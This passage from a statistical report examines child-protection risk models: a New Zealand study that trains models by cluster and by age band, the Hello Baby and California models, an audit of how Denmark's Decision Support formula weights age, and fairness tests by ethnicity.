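They put the seven on a common scale and used principal component analysis to replace them with three weighted combinations that keep much of the variation. Then they ran k-means clustering, which assigns each child to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its children, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. They chose four clusters because a fifth would have made the groups only slightly tighter.

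| Cluster | Children | Average age | Earlier referrals | Earlier substantiated findings | Other children reported at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,658 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5,544 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 17,901 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8,187 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

Cluster 1 consists mostly of young children with short histories. Children in clusters 2 and 3 are about 11 years old on average, but those in cluster 2 have more than four times as many earlier referrals as those in cluster 3. Children in cluster 4 tend to appear in referrals that name several other children.

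Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis trained a LASSO model on 70% of each cluster and tested it on the other 30%. They did the same for all the children together.

| Model | AUC | True positive rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 0.68 | 64 | 37 |
| Cluster 1 | 0.70 | 63 | 34 |
| Cluster 2 | 0.63 | 62 | 40 |
| Cluster 3 | 0.63 | 57 | 39 |
| Cluster 4 | 0.68 | 66 | 38 |

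The two clusters with younger children had the highest AUCs, so the researchers also trained models by age band. Some of these bands overlap:

| Age band | AUC | True positive rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0.71 | 67 | 36 |
| Newborn to 5 | 0.70 | 66 | 38 |
| Newborn to 10 | 0.68 | 66 | 39 |
| Newborn to 15 | 0.68 | 64 | 37 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.68 | 63 | 37 |
| 11 to 15 | 0.67 | 60 | 36 |

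They offer two possible explanations, that the data lack important risk factors for older children, such as information about fathers, or that models are simply more accurate for children under five. They cite Palusci for the second explanation, but that study did not test a predictive model. They suggest that some ages might need separate models, but they say the differences between the models were not significant and ask for more evidence.

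### The size of chance variation

Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis give no confidence intervals, but a reader can estimate them. If A is the AUC, p the number of test children with the outcome and n the number without, a standard approximation is

standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (p × n)}

The test data included about 7,100 children from cluster 1. If 48% of them had the outcome, as in the whole sample, the standard error of that cluster's 0.70 is 0.006. Cluster 2 had about 1,660 test children, so its 0.63 has a standard error of 0.014. The gap of 0.07 between the two clusters has a standard error of √(0.006² + 0.014²), or about 0.015, and a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.10. Cluster 3 is larger than cluster 2, so its gap from cluster 1 has a narrower interval, about 0.05 to 0.09.

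The approximation agrees with Barmomanesh's thesis, which gives a 95% interval of 0.689 to 0.704 for a pooled two-year model tested on 17,843 children. That interval implies a standard error of 0.0039, the same as the formula gives. The assumed base rate has little effect, since even a rate of 75% in cluster 2 would raise that cluster's standard error only to 0.015. Siblings in the sample make the true uncertainty somewhat larger, but the standard error of the gap would have to more than double before chance could plausibly explain it.

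The clusters' AUCs therefore do differ, despite the researchers' description. The evidence for a difference between age bands is weaker. The study doesn't report the size of each band, but if there were 4,000 newborns and 16,000 children aged 11 to 15, the 0.04 gap between their AUCs would have a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. Rounding each AUC to two decimals could change the gap by up to another 0.01.

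### Why the gap doesn't settle the choice

Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis compared separate models with one another, each tested on different children, so even a real gap between clusters doesn't show that separate training helped. To decide whether cluster 1 needs its own model, a developer has to know how well the pooled model ranks the children in that cluster. If the pooled model's AUC among them is 0.70, the same as the separate model's, separate training gained nothing. If it is 0.66, separate training gained 0.04. The published results are consistent with both possibilities.

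The pooled model's 0.68 can't replace that missing number, because it comes from ranking all the children together. Clustering puts similar children together, which removes many of the easy comparisons between children with very different risks. Suppose children fall into four equal groups with true risks of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A model that gives every child exactly the right risk has an AUC of 0.75. If a developer puts the two lower-risk groups in one cluster and the two higher-risk groups in another, the AUC within each cluster is only 0.62, although no child's score has changed.

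In New Zealand, the models for ages 6 to 10 and 11 to 15 had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.67, while the two clusters with an average age of about 11 had 0.63. The clusters probably had lower AUCs because each contained a narrower range of children. An age band includes children with twelve earlier referrals as well as children with two, and a model can easily rank one above the other. The clusters separated those children. But the narrower range can't explain all the differences in AUC, because earlier referrals vary least in cluster 1, which has the highest AUC. One referral may raise a toddler's risk much more than a thirteenth raises an older child's.

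The study's design would also have complicated a direct comparison. The researchers randomly split the full sample into training and test sets and split each cluster separately, so some of a cluster's test children were probably in the pooled model's training data. When a mother's age was missing, they filled in the overall average for the pooled model and the cluster's average for the separate models. They also split the data by child, so siblings could be in both the training and test sets. This could have inflated the AUC most in cluster 4, where the average child was reported along with four others.

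Lockdowns during the follow-up period may have made the outcome harder to predict for school-age children, because the loss of school reports could have hidden further referrals. The period included New Zealand's first lockdown in 2020 and, for children referred late in 2019, the lockdown of August and September 2021. Barmomanesh's thesis shows that schools made an average of 61 reports a week during the 2021 lockdown, compared with 153 in the same weeks of 2019. However, the lockdowns covered only a small part of each child's two-year follow-up, so they probably explain little of the gap.

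The 2025 thesis doesn't include the missing comparison. Its clustering section repeats the 2023 AUCs for the same clusters and age bands. Elsewhere, the thesis reports that the pooled model has a large calibration error for newborns. This is consistent with the separate newborn model's high AUC, because a model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated.

### Models built for one age

Agencies sometimes need a model for a single age because they make the decision only at that age. Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme, which began as a pilot in September 2020, offers support to all families with newborns and puts the most effort into reaching those at highest risk. The county runs a model about six weeks after each birth, using birth certificates and records of the family's contact with child protection, homelessness services and the courts. Parents can opt out.

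*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes the Hello Baby model, which was developed with data on 52,520 births from 2012 to 2015. The proxy outcome was removal before the third birthday, which happened to 1.8% of the children. The researchers trained a LASSO model on 39,365 of the births and tested it on the other 13,155, keeping siblings and half-siblings in the same set. The AUC was 0.93 (95% interval 0.92 to 0.95).

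Among the 5% of test babies with the highest scores, 19.9% later entered care, and they made up 54.1% of all the babies who did. The paper swaps the labels, giving 19.9% as recall (the true positive rate) and 54.1% as precision (the positive predictive value). We can check this against the counts, since 19.9% of the roughly 658 babies in the top 5% is 131, or just over half of the nearly 240 babies who entered care.

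The model was also much better than simple rules at finding children in serious danger. Babies in the top 5% of its risk scores were 5.5 times as likely as other babies to die or nearly die from violence, accidents or maltreatment. The ratio was about three for babies with teenage mothers, and for a similar number of babies picked at random from families on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers did not compare the model with one trained on children of all ages.

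*Predicting youth at high risk of aging out of foster care*, by Ahn, Gil and Putnam-Hornstein, uses 28 years of California records to predict which young people who enter foster care between the ages of 12 and 14 will leave by 18 without a permanent family. The best models used many decision trees. When they flagged the riskiest 30%, they identified half of those who later left without a permanent family, four to six years in advance, and 39% of the flags were wrong. These figures imply that about 37% of the whole group left without a permanent family (0.30 × 0.61 / 0.50 = 0.37).

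| | Hello Baby | New Zealand newborn model | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a score | All babies born in the county | Newborns whom someone has referred | Young people who entered foster care at 12 to 14 |
| Outcome | Removal before age three | Further child protection concern within two years | Leaving care by 18 without a permanent family |
| Base rate | 1.8% | 48% across all ages | About 37% |
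| Main result | AUC 0.93 | AUC 0.71 | 61% of flags correct |

A developer can't use AUCs from different studies to judge how age affects performance. The two newborn models both use LASSO, yet their AUCs differ by 0.22, five times the gap between the youngest and oldest age bands in New Zealand. That difference must come from the children, the outcomes and the records. Hello Baby scores every birth, including thousands of babies whose parents have no history with county services and who are easy to rank below babies from families in crisis. The New Zealand model ranks only newborns who have already been referred. Any AUC for the California model would measure yet another task, ranking young people who are all in care.

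Positive predictive values can't be compared directly either, because the base rates differ. In California, 61% of flags were correct, three times Hello Baby's 19.9%. But 61% is only 1.7 times the base rate in California, while 19.9% is 11 times Hello Baby's base rate.

### A rule for choosing

To compare the options fairly, the developer splits the data once, by family. The developer then trains a pooled model, a pooled model with age interactions and a separate model for each age group, using the same training children, predictors and outcome. All of the approaches then score the same test children in each age band.

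Testing on the same children also makes the comparison more precise. If the sample by chance includes many infants who are hard to rank, all the models' AUCs fall together and the differences between them change less. The developer can estimate a confidence interval for each difference by resampling families. Comparisons within very small age bands still need caution. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares pairs of medical models within groups of patients, finds that the chance of detecting a difference falls sharply as groups get narrower, and that ordinary confidence intervals are somewhat too narrow in very small groups.

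Age bands should follow the agency's decisions or known errors in the model. K-means groups children with similar records, and those groups may not match the children a pooled model ranks badly. Neher and Wolfson's tree method searches for errors directly. In their heart attack data, it repeatedly selected age across several models and all three performance measures.

A sensible default is the simple pooled model. The developer should move to interactions if they improve performance in some age band by more than chance would explain, and by enough to change decisions, without making another band clearly worse. Separate models should have to pass the same test against the model with interactions. For example, an agency that predicts removal might get these invented results:

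| Age band | Removals in test data | Pooled AUC | AUC with interactions | Separate AUC | Separate minus pooled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 120 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) |
| 1 to 6 | 300 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) |
| 7 to 12 | 90 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 | −0.04 (−0.08 to 0.00) |
| 13 to 17 | 400 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | +0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |

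The separate model for infants clearly performs better than the pooled model, but adding age interactions to the pooled model achieves almost the same gain. The separate model for ages 7 to 12 probably performs worse than the pooled model because it was trained on few removals. The agency should choose the model with interactions if the gain for infants is large enough to matter at its threshold. For example, most agencies would consider the change worthwhile if the pooled model flagged 54 of the 120 infants who entered care and the model with interactions flagged 64, with the same number of false positives.

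If interaction terms had raised the infants' AUC only to 0.71, the agency could train a separate model for infants and keep the pooled model for everyone else. Before ranking everyone on one list, it would have to check that equal scores from the two models correspond to equal risk. If the infant model understated risk, infants could rank below teenagers who were in less danger.

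## Auditing how a model uses age: the Danish Decision Support tool

Most tests of how a model treats each age need records of what happened to individual children, which agencies rarely release to outsiders. An auditor who has only the model's formula can still work out how much age counts in the score. Hansen and colleagues did this for Decision Support, a Danish tool that scored referrals from 1 to 10. They obtained the formula through a freedom of information request, but the training data were too sensitive to release, and the developers declined to share their code or evaluation results.

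Researchers at Aarhus University and VIA University College developed the tool because Danish social workers must assess every referral within 24 hours and the number of referrals was rising. They trained it on about 120,000 referrals from 2014 and 2015. A referral had the proxy outcome if any of these followed within 180 days:

- the child's removal
- a severe referral
- a preventive measure, which under Danish law can be anything from practical help for the family to a place in a youth club.

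Hansen and colleagues could not determine whether the developers counted every kind of preventive measure. If the developers did, a place in a youth club counted as much as removing a child from home.

### From the published formula to a score

The developers started with about 300 possible predictors. They used LASSO on half of the training data to choose among them, then ordinary regression on the other half to set the weights. Nine predictors remained. The formula rescales each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so the weights are hard to read directly. The term for age, for example, is

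0.0541 × (age − 9.6308) / 4.8251

Dividing 0.0541 by 4.8251 gives 0.0112, the amount that each year of age adds. Doing the same for every predictor and combining the constants gives

raw score = −0.0354 + 0.0112 × age + additions for the child's history and the reason for the referral

The additions are easier to judge when converted into years of age:

| Item | Adds to raw score | Same effect as |
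|---|---|---|
| A referral in the past 90 days | 0.044 | 4.0 years of age |
| A referral 91–180 days ago | 0.033 | 2.9 years |
| Reason: crime by the child | 0.060 | 5.4 years |
| Reason: substance abuse by a parent | 0.102 | 9.1 years |
| Reason: physical or sexual abuse of the child | 0.148 | 13.2 years |
| A preventive measure in the past 180 days | 0.065 | 5.8 years |
| A removal in the past year | 0.027 | 2.4 years |
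| A removal one to five years ago | 0.028 | 2.5 years |

A referral in the past 90 days adds more than an older one because it appears in two predictors, the 90-day count and the 180-day count. The age difference between a newborn and a 17-year-old adds 0.19, more than a report of physical or sexual abuse adds.

Social workers saw only a whole number. The developers used the decile boundaries of the raw scores in their data as cutoffs:

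| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.110 | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.186 | 0.237 | none |

The formula's constant also shows the base rate, because in a regression whose predictors are all measured from their averages, the constant equals the average outcome. The published constant is 0.1175, so about 12% of referrals had the proxy outcome. A raw score is therefore a rough estimate of probability, and a score of 10 starts at about 24%, twice the average. Hansen and colleagues estimated from national statistics that around 70% of cases had the outcome, but the statistic they used counts all children with a preventive measure in place at the end of the year, whether or not it followed a recent referral.

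### Three invented children

A counterfactual profile is an invented case that an auditor enters into a model. The auditor changes one detail, holds the rest constant and sees how the score moves. Some details have to change together. A child with a referral in the past 90 days, for instance, must also have one in the past 180. Hansen and colleagues compared these three children, none of whom had any earlier history:

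| | 17-year-old, no referral | 12-year-old, referred for skipping school | Newborn, referred for a parent's substance abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.0354 | −0.0354 | −0.0354 |
| Age | 0.1906 | 0.1345 | 0 |
| One recent referral | 0 | 0.0443 | 0.0443 |
| Substance abuse | 0 | 0 | 0.1020 |
| Raw score | 0.155 | 0.143 | 0.111 |
| Score | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The newborn seems to be in the most danger but gets the lowest score. One objection is that the tool ran only when a referral arrived, so it would never have scored a 17-year-old whom nobody had referred. That would leave only the 12-year-old and the newborn to compare.

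But counting referrals as the developers did brings the 17-year-old back. *Mitigerende foranstaltninger* (2021), a document on the tool's risks by TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, the Aarhus research centre that helped develop it, says both counts cover earlier referrals. The averages in the formula confirm this. The average number of referrals in the past 180 days is 0.77, and it would be at least 1 if the count included the referral that staff were assessing. A first referral therefore adds nothing to the counts, and Hansen and colleagues added 0.044 too much for the two younger children.

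The correction makes the tool look worse. The table gives scores for children on their first referral:

| Child and reason for referral | Current referral counted | Current referral not counted |
|---|---|---|
| 17-year-old, skipping school | 9 | 8 |
| 12-year-old, skipping school | 7 | 5 |
| One-year-old, physical or sexual abuse | 8 | 6 |
| Newborn, substance abuse by a parent | 6 | 4 |

The "unreferred" 17-year-old has the same raw score, 8, as a 17-year-old on a first referral for skipping school. That is two points above a one-year-old referred for abuse and four above the newborn. Referrals like this teenager's would not be rare, since at least 90% of the referrals in the data gave none of the three reasons that add to the score.

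For a child with no history and an ordinary reason for referral, age alone decides the score:

| Age | 0–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–11 | 12–13 | 14 | 15–16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Anyone auditing a model this way should check how each predictor is coded before trusting a profile. Without that check, an auditor could reject a profile that describes a common case or accept one whose values never occur together.

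### Whether age deserves so much weight

Hansen and colleagues call the tool discriminatory because it gives different scores to cases that differ only in age. They found no research showing that age causes a higher risk of maltreatment, and no sign of a general crisis among Danish teenagers that could justify the scores.

A variable can predict an outcome without causing it. A teenager's high score may be a fair estimate of what the authorities will do but still misstate the danger to the child. The formula doesn't show how much the likelihood of official action differs from the actual danger at each age.

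The auditors' strongest example also counts against ignoring age. They ask whether a parent's substance abuse should count as less dangerous for a one-year-old, who depends on the parent completely, than for a 17-year-old. On a first referral for this reason, the one-year-old scores 4 and the 17-year-old scores 10. If the developers deleted age from the formula, both would get the same score, but by the auditors' reasoning the one-year-old's should be higher.

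The formula shows one error even without outcome data. A newborn on a first referral for an ordinary reason has a raw score of −0.035, or a −3.5% chance of the outcome, and the raw score stays below zero until the child turns four. Since a real rate can't be negative, the model must understate the rate of the proxy outcome for these children, and by more if authorities often step in soon after birth.

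The cause is the single weight on age, which makes the raw score rise in a straight line from birth. Missing history has a smaller effect. From the average of 0.1175, a newborn's score falls by 0.108 for age, 0.035 for having no recent referrals or services, and 0.010 for an ordinary reason for referral. Filling the gaps in babies' records would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Would unreferred children remove the effect?

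Hansen and colleagues suggest that the training data also include children whom nobody has referred, which they expect would make age less likely to be the strongest predictor. About 88% of the referrals in the existing data were not followed by any of the three outcomes, so the model had plenty of cases with and without those outcomes to learn from. Crown Princess Mary Center's *CPH Tech Policy Brief #6*, which two of the auditors helped write, therefore uses a poor comparison when it likens the data to teaching someone to tell good apples from bad using only bad ones.

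Adding unreferred children could strengthen the link between age and the outcome. Suppose a country has 100,000 toddlers and 100,000 teenagers. People refer 4,000 of the toddlers and 8,000 of the teenagers, and the outcome occurs for 8% of the referred toddlers, 16% of the referred teenagers and no unreferred children. Teenagers are then twice as likely as toddlers to have the outcome among referred children, but four times as likely among all children (1,280 teenagers against 320 toddlers). National figures are consistent with such a link, since placements outside the home rise with age among all Danish children.

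A linear model that also knows which children have been referred would respond differently:

| | Actual rate (%) | Linear model trained on all children (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Referred toddlers | 8 | 13.0 |
| Referred teenagers | 16 | 13.5 |

The age gap almost disappears here because most of the children in the data are now unreferred and have no outcome at any age, so the regression gives age very little weight. But its predictions are wrong for both groups of referred children, the only ones the tool would score. A tree-based model could learn the true rates from the same data, and its predictions would show the age gap again.

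The suggestion also requires labels for the unreferred children. Labels based on the registers would classify nearly all of them as well treated, including those whose abuse never came to light, and a model trained on those labels would learn to predict that unreported babies are safe.

### Other faults in the method

The audit found several other problems, and they are less serious than the treatment of age.

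The developers rescaled the predictors before splitting the data into training and test cases, so information from the test cases leaked into training. Hansen and colleagues expect the tool's true performance to be below the stated AUC of about 0.75, and cite research in which leaks had large effects. This leak was probably harmless, because the average age in the 84,000 training referrals will be almost the same as in all 120,000, and ordinary regression makes the same predictions however its predictors are scaled. Splitting the data by referral is a more plausible source of leakage, since it could put one referral about a child in the training data and another in the test data. Even then, a model with nine predictors has little capacity to memorize individual children.

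Hansen and colleagues say that using severe referrals as both predictors and outcomes creates self-fulfilling prophecies. Using past events to predict later events of the same kind is normal, but the prediction would be circular if the current referral also counted as the outcome. The weights suggest that it did not, because a referral for abuse adds only 0.15 to the raw score. It would add close to 0.9 if every such referral automatically had the outcome. A prediction could still look correct because two people reported the same incident a few days apart.

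It is also unclear how much the predictors and outcomes overlap. The audit lists a crime by the child as one of the three kinds of severe referral. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter lists a crime by the parents instead, although the predictor in the formula is a crime by the child.

Finally, the model gives a removal in the past year a negative weight and a removal in the past five years a positive one. Any removal in the past year also falls within the past five, so both weights apply and the raw score rises by 0.027, compared with 0.028 for a removal two years ago. Hansen and colleagues call the weights inconsistent, but this difference is too small to matter.

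### The pilot with 208 cases

The municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring tried the tool on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. Social workers first finished handling each case and gave their own risk score from 1 to 10. Then they saw the tool's score, with no explanation of it, and could revise theirs. Because the casework was over, the tool could not affect what happened to these families. No one asked the parents for consent.

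In one case, a two-year-old had been referred on suspicion of neglect. The social worker gave a score of 9 and kept it after the tool gave a 1. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the tool's score must have come from age alone, because any other predictor above zero would have raised it to at least 2. This is further evidence that the tool did not count the current referral.

In another case, the tool gave a score of 10 to a 16-year-old referred for a crime. The social worker had first given a 4, then raised it to 8. Under the formula, a first referral of this kind would score 9, so this teenager probably had an earlier referral or service on file.

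Social workers revised their scores in 21% of cases, or about 44 of the 208. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign of some trust in the tool. The pilot did not follow the children, so it can't show whether the revised scores were better. The two cases above are striking examples rather than a random sample, but they suggest how the tool could do harm even when staff think for themselves. A social worker may reject an absurdly low score for a toddler yet accept a high one for a teenager because it looks more believable.

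Some disagreement was inevitable because the two scales worked differently. About half of the social workers' final scores were 5, 6 or 7. The tool's cutoffs spread referrals evenly from 1 to 10, so only about 30% fell in that range. A social worker and the tool could therefore rank children's risk in the same order and still give them different scores.

The social workers had a more basic objection to a single score. They ask first whether a child is in danger now, and then what will happen in the long run if the family gets no help. A baby with a violent parent and a teenager who has slowly stopped going to school may both need help, but perhaps only the baby needs it that day. The tool counted urgent removals and later offers of support as the same outcome, so its score could not distinguish immediate danger from long-term risk.

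### The developers' second version

Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues, who developed the tool, call age the most important issue they found when they checked for unfair differences (*Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling*, 2024).

The developers' second version used XGBoost with 126 predictors to predict a single outcome, removal within a year, and had an AUC of 0.84. It left out sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, and it ranked each child only against others of the same age. Hansen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody outside the team knew whether the new version dealt with age, but the developers' March 2021 document already describes the same-age ranking.

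Villumsen and colleagues also acknowledge that scores based on very little information, as can happen with newborns and first referrals, may be misleading. They planned either to flag such scores or to withhold them. Withholding them would protect some babies from a falsely reassuring score, but it would leave social workers without a score in the cases they know least about.

An auditor could not repeat the arithmetic above for the second version, because XGBoost has no short formula. The auditor could still test counterfactual profiles if the developers let them enter invented cases and see the results. A useful test would compare two newborns on a first referral, identical except that one was referred for a parent's substance abuse and the other for a minor worry. Villumsen and colleagues say the content of the current referral does not affect the score, but the 2021 document lists information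 about that referral among the predictors. If the content has no effect, the two newborns would get the same score.

### What became of the Danish projects

The second version was never used in real cases. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Baggrund for juridiske analyser* (2022) describes a pilot planned for late summer 2021 in which social workers would have used the score during casework and recorded it in the child's file. By then the project was facing criticism. Ratner and Schrøder, in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, recount how a magazine exposed the age bias with the help of a science student, and how a legal scholar then questioned whether the tool was lawful. Danish authorities have to consider which information they need about each child, and a model that collects the same data about everyone doesn't allow them to do that.

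The project's lawyers confirmed in March 2022 that they considered a test on real cases legal. The team did not consider this a firm enough basis for the test and cancelled it, along with a planned randomized trial. According to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i Fokus* (2023), social workers would instead try the tool on fictional cases before the project ended in late 2024. Without real cases, the researchers could not learn whether the corrected scores helped staff find children of any age who were in danger.

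Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection between 2017 and 2022, and found that none had been fully implemented:

| Project | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gladsaxe municipality | Find families at risk before anyone referred them, using data such as parents' unemployment and missed dental appointments | Halted before completion after a public outcry over surveillance |
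| Decision Support | Score the risk to referred children | Piloted on finished cases, then limited to fictional ones |
| An unnamed municipality | Pick out urgent referrals among about 7,000 a year | Low accuracy and little trust from staff; kept running in the background |
| Another unnamed municipality | Find referrals in an email inbox and mark words suggesting urgency | Kept running, with no sign that it changed practice |

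After watching the earlier controversies, both unnamed municipalities chose to build something more modest. One showed staff its classifications only at weekly meetings, after they had decided which referrals to handle first. The other avoided prediction and used its program to save staff time searching the inbox.

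## Testing for differences between ethnic groups

Hansen and colleagues could read the weight that the Danish tool gives to age from its formula. This is seldom possible for ethnicity, because developers tend to leave it out, as they did in the second Danish version, the Allegheny tool and New Zealand's 2017 model. Ethnicity can still affect a score through records that differ between groups, such as earlier referrals, and through the outcome the model learns to predict.

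### Unequal attention in the predictors and the outcome

Suppose two groups of families treat their children equally well, but the police visit one group more often and make a referral after each visit. Children in the group visited more often have two earlier referrals on average, and the other children have one. A model that starts at 2% and adds three percentage points for each earlier referral predicts an average risk of 8% for the first group and 5% for the second. The police keep visiting the first group more often, so its children also have more referrals and investigations afterwards, and the higher prediction looks correct.

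Good calibration doesn't rule this out. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 referred children in each group suffer maltreatment over two years, but the agency records 160 of these cases among the watched children and only 80 among the others. A model perfectly calibrated to the recorded cases in both groups would predict an average risk of 16% for the watched children and 8% for the others. Suppose also that, within each group, the agency misses the same share of cases at every score. Then an agency that ranks children by score would treat a watched child and another child who both score 16% as equally urgent, although their real risks are 20% and 40%.

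*Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project* (Rea and Erasmus, 2017) describes how the damage can build up through a "ratchet" effect, in which closer surveillance of one group leads to more official involvement, which then seems to justify closer surveillance. Children at risk in other groups may get too little help as a result.

Bias could plausibly begin with referrals. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites several studies that suggest doctors are more likely to report possible abuse if the child is Black and to overlook it if the child is White. In New Zealand, Māori children made up 55% of the sample in Barmomanesh's thesis but accounted for 60% of the records of earlier referrals and 65% of the records of earlier substantiated findings. Either unequal treatment at each step or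 a difference in need would produce that pattern.

### The case that needs differ

Poverty is more common in some ethnic groups than others, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that it causes maltreatment. They also cite Drake and colleagues, who found that racial differences in substantiated abuse across the United States largely match the differences in infant mortality, low birth weight and premature birth. Caseworkers' decisions don't affect birth weight, so the match suggests that the same hardships contribute to both the abuse and the poor infant health. In several studies, controlling for income shrank the racial gaps in referrals and foster care, and in some cases reversed them.

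If one ethnic group has greater need, a model that gave every group the same average score would understate the danger to children in that group, and they would get less help as a result.

Other research finds unequal treatment of similar cases. In Michigan, Baron and colleagues compared calls about Black and White children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care. The researchers attributed at most 19% of this disparity to the staff who screen calls, so even a perfectly fair screening tool would leave most of it. But their measure of future maltreatment, another investigation within six months, is itself an official record.

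New Zealand's child protection agency looked for both causes in ten years of records up to March 2020. Oranga Tamariki's *Factors associated with disparities experienced by Māori children* (2023) compares Māori children with children of European and other backgrounds, leaving out Pacific children who are not also Māori. It examines children's first referral, first assessment, first family conference or written agreement, and first placement away from home. Māori children were more likely to experience each of these. The differences shrank after the analysts controlled for parents' income, benefits, criminal history and other factors, but disappeared only for placements.

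That result doesn't settle the question, because the choice of controls could make the remaining gap overstate or understate unfair treatment. The analysts had no information about the nature of the safety concern, so some of the gap could reflect more serious cases. They also controlled for parents' own history with the agency. If the agency treated those parents unfairly a generation ago, this control hides some of the unfairness the analysts were looking for.

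Harms recorded outside the agency would be better evidence. In the example of the watched families, watched children with a score of 16% would have half as many serious injuries as other children with the same score, and hospital records might show the difference. If injury rates at each score were the same in both groups, one group's higher average score would more likely reflect greater need. Broken bones and deaths would be safer measures than diagnoses of abuse, which could be affected by the doctors' bias described above.

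Rea and Erasmus describe the gold standard as an independent panel of experts reading detailed case notes, but say this is too slow for large numbers of children. A panel could instead read a random sample of a few hundred cases with names and ethnicity removed. The four tests that follow all compare scores with what agencies later recorded. None had a panel's findings, even for a sample.

### New Zealand's 2017 intake project

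Rea and Erasmus trained a logistic regression on 60,984 children referred in 2013, using 17 variables from child protection and benefit records. The outcome was the broad one in Barmomanesh's thesis, measured over two years. They compared the model with social workers' decisions about 28,033 children under 15 who had been referred in the first half of 2014 and had no open case. Social workers had sent 63% of these children for further assessment, so the researchers set the model to select 63% as well.

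The results by ethnicity, in percent, were:

| | NZ European | Māori | Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 56 | 61 | 46 |
| Sent for assessment by social workers | 75 | 66 | 66 |
| Sent for assessment by the model | 70 | 79 | 60 |
| True positive rate, social workers | 78 | 71 | 74 |
| True positive rate, model | 80 | 86 | 72 |
| False positive rate, social workers | 70 | 58 | 59 |
| False positive rate, model | 57 | 68 | 51 |
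| Positive predictive value, social workers | 58 | 65 | 52 |
| Positive predictive value, model | 64 | 66 | 55 |

Compared with social workers' decisions, the model would have raised the share of Māori children sent for assessment by 13 percentage points and lowered the share in the other two groups. It would also have reversed the order of the groups' false positive rates. Among children without the outcome, European children were the most likely to face an unnecessary assessment under social workers, while Māori children would have been the most likely under the model.

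The model classified more children correctly in all three groups, by four to six percentage points. But by Rea and Erasmus's own figures, it sent more Māori children who did not have the outcome (68% against 58%) and slightly fewer Pacific children who did (72% against 74%). This contradicts their claim that it sent more children with the outcome and fewer without it, whatever their ethnicity.

They give two possible explanations for the shift towards Māori children. Social workers may have been sending too few Māori children and too many others. Or the outcome may exaggerate the risk to Māori children, because it depends on findings, plans and repeat assessments that reflect their over-representation in the system. The social workers' positive predictive value seems to support the first explanation, since the Māori children they sent were the most likely to have the outcome. But this value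 is calculated from the same outcome that may exaggerate the risk, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

Missing data weaken the comparison further. The agency had not recorded an ethnicity for 22% of children referred in 2014, and almost three-quarters of these children's referrals went no further. The rates for the groups in the table are therefore too high, perhaps by different amounts. Suppose that for every 100 children recorded as European, there were another 30 European children with no recorded ethnicity, and that social workers sent 39% of those 30, the actual rate for children of unknown ethnicity. The European rate would fall from 75% to 67%, almost the same as the recorded Māori rate.

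The researchers also tried adding ethnicity to the model, which raised its accuracy only from 66% to 67%. Māori ethnicity was closely related to the benefit records already in the model, so the model already had most of the information that ethnicity provides.

### The 2025 thesis

Barmomanesh tested newer models with linked data from several agencies and a four-year outcome, this time keeping children from the same referral together when splitting the data. The best ranking came from XGBoost, with an overall AUC of 0.739 against 0.719 for LASSO. For about 16,200 held-out children, at a threshold of 50% predicted risk, XGBoost gave:

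| | Māori | All other children |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.734 |
| Flagged (%) | 78 | 50 |
| True positive rate (%) | 87 | 67 |
| False positive rate (%) | 63 | 32 |
| Had the outcome, among the top 5% of scores (%) | 94 | 88 |

Calibration was good overall, and where it failed, the model tended to underestimate the recorded risk for Māori children. In the highest-scoring twentieth, 94% of Māori children had the outcome, compared with 88% of other children. With an ordinary logistic regression, about 30% of Māori children in the lowest-scoring twentieth had the outcome, compared with about 25% of other children.

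Among children who did not go on to have the outcome, Māori children were twice as likely as others to be flagged, so their false positive rate was twice as high. The rates in the table imply that 64% of Māori children and 51% of the others had the outcome, and that the positive predictive values were almost equal, at about 71% and 69%. With base rates that far apart, the false positive rates could be equal only if another measure became less equal. Barmomanesh considers a gap acceptable if the lower rate is at least 80% of the higher one. Here the lower false positive rate was only about half the higher one, and the more accurate algorithm did not bring them closer.

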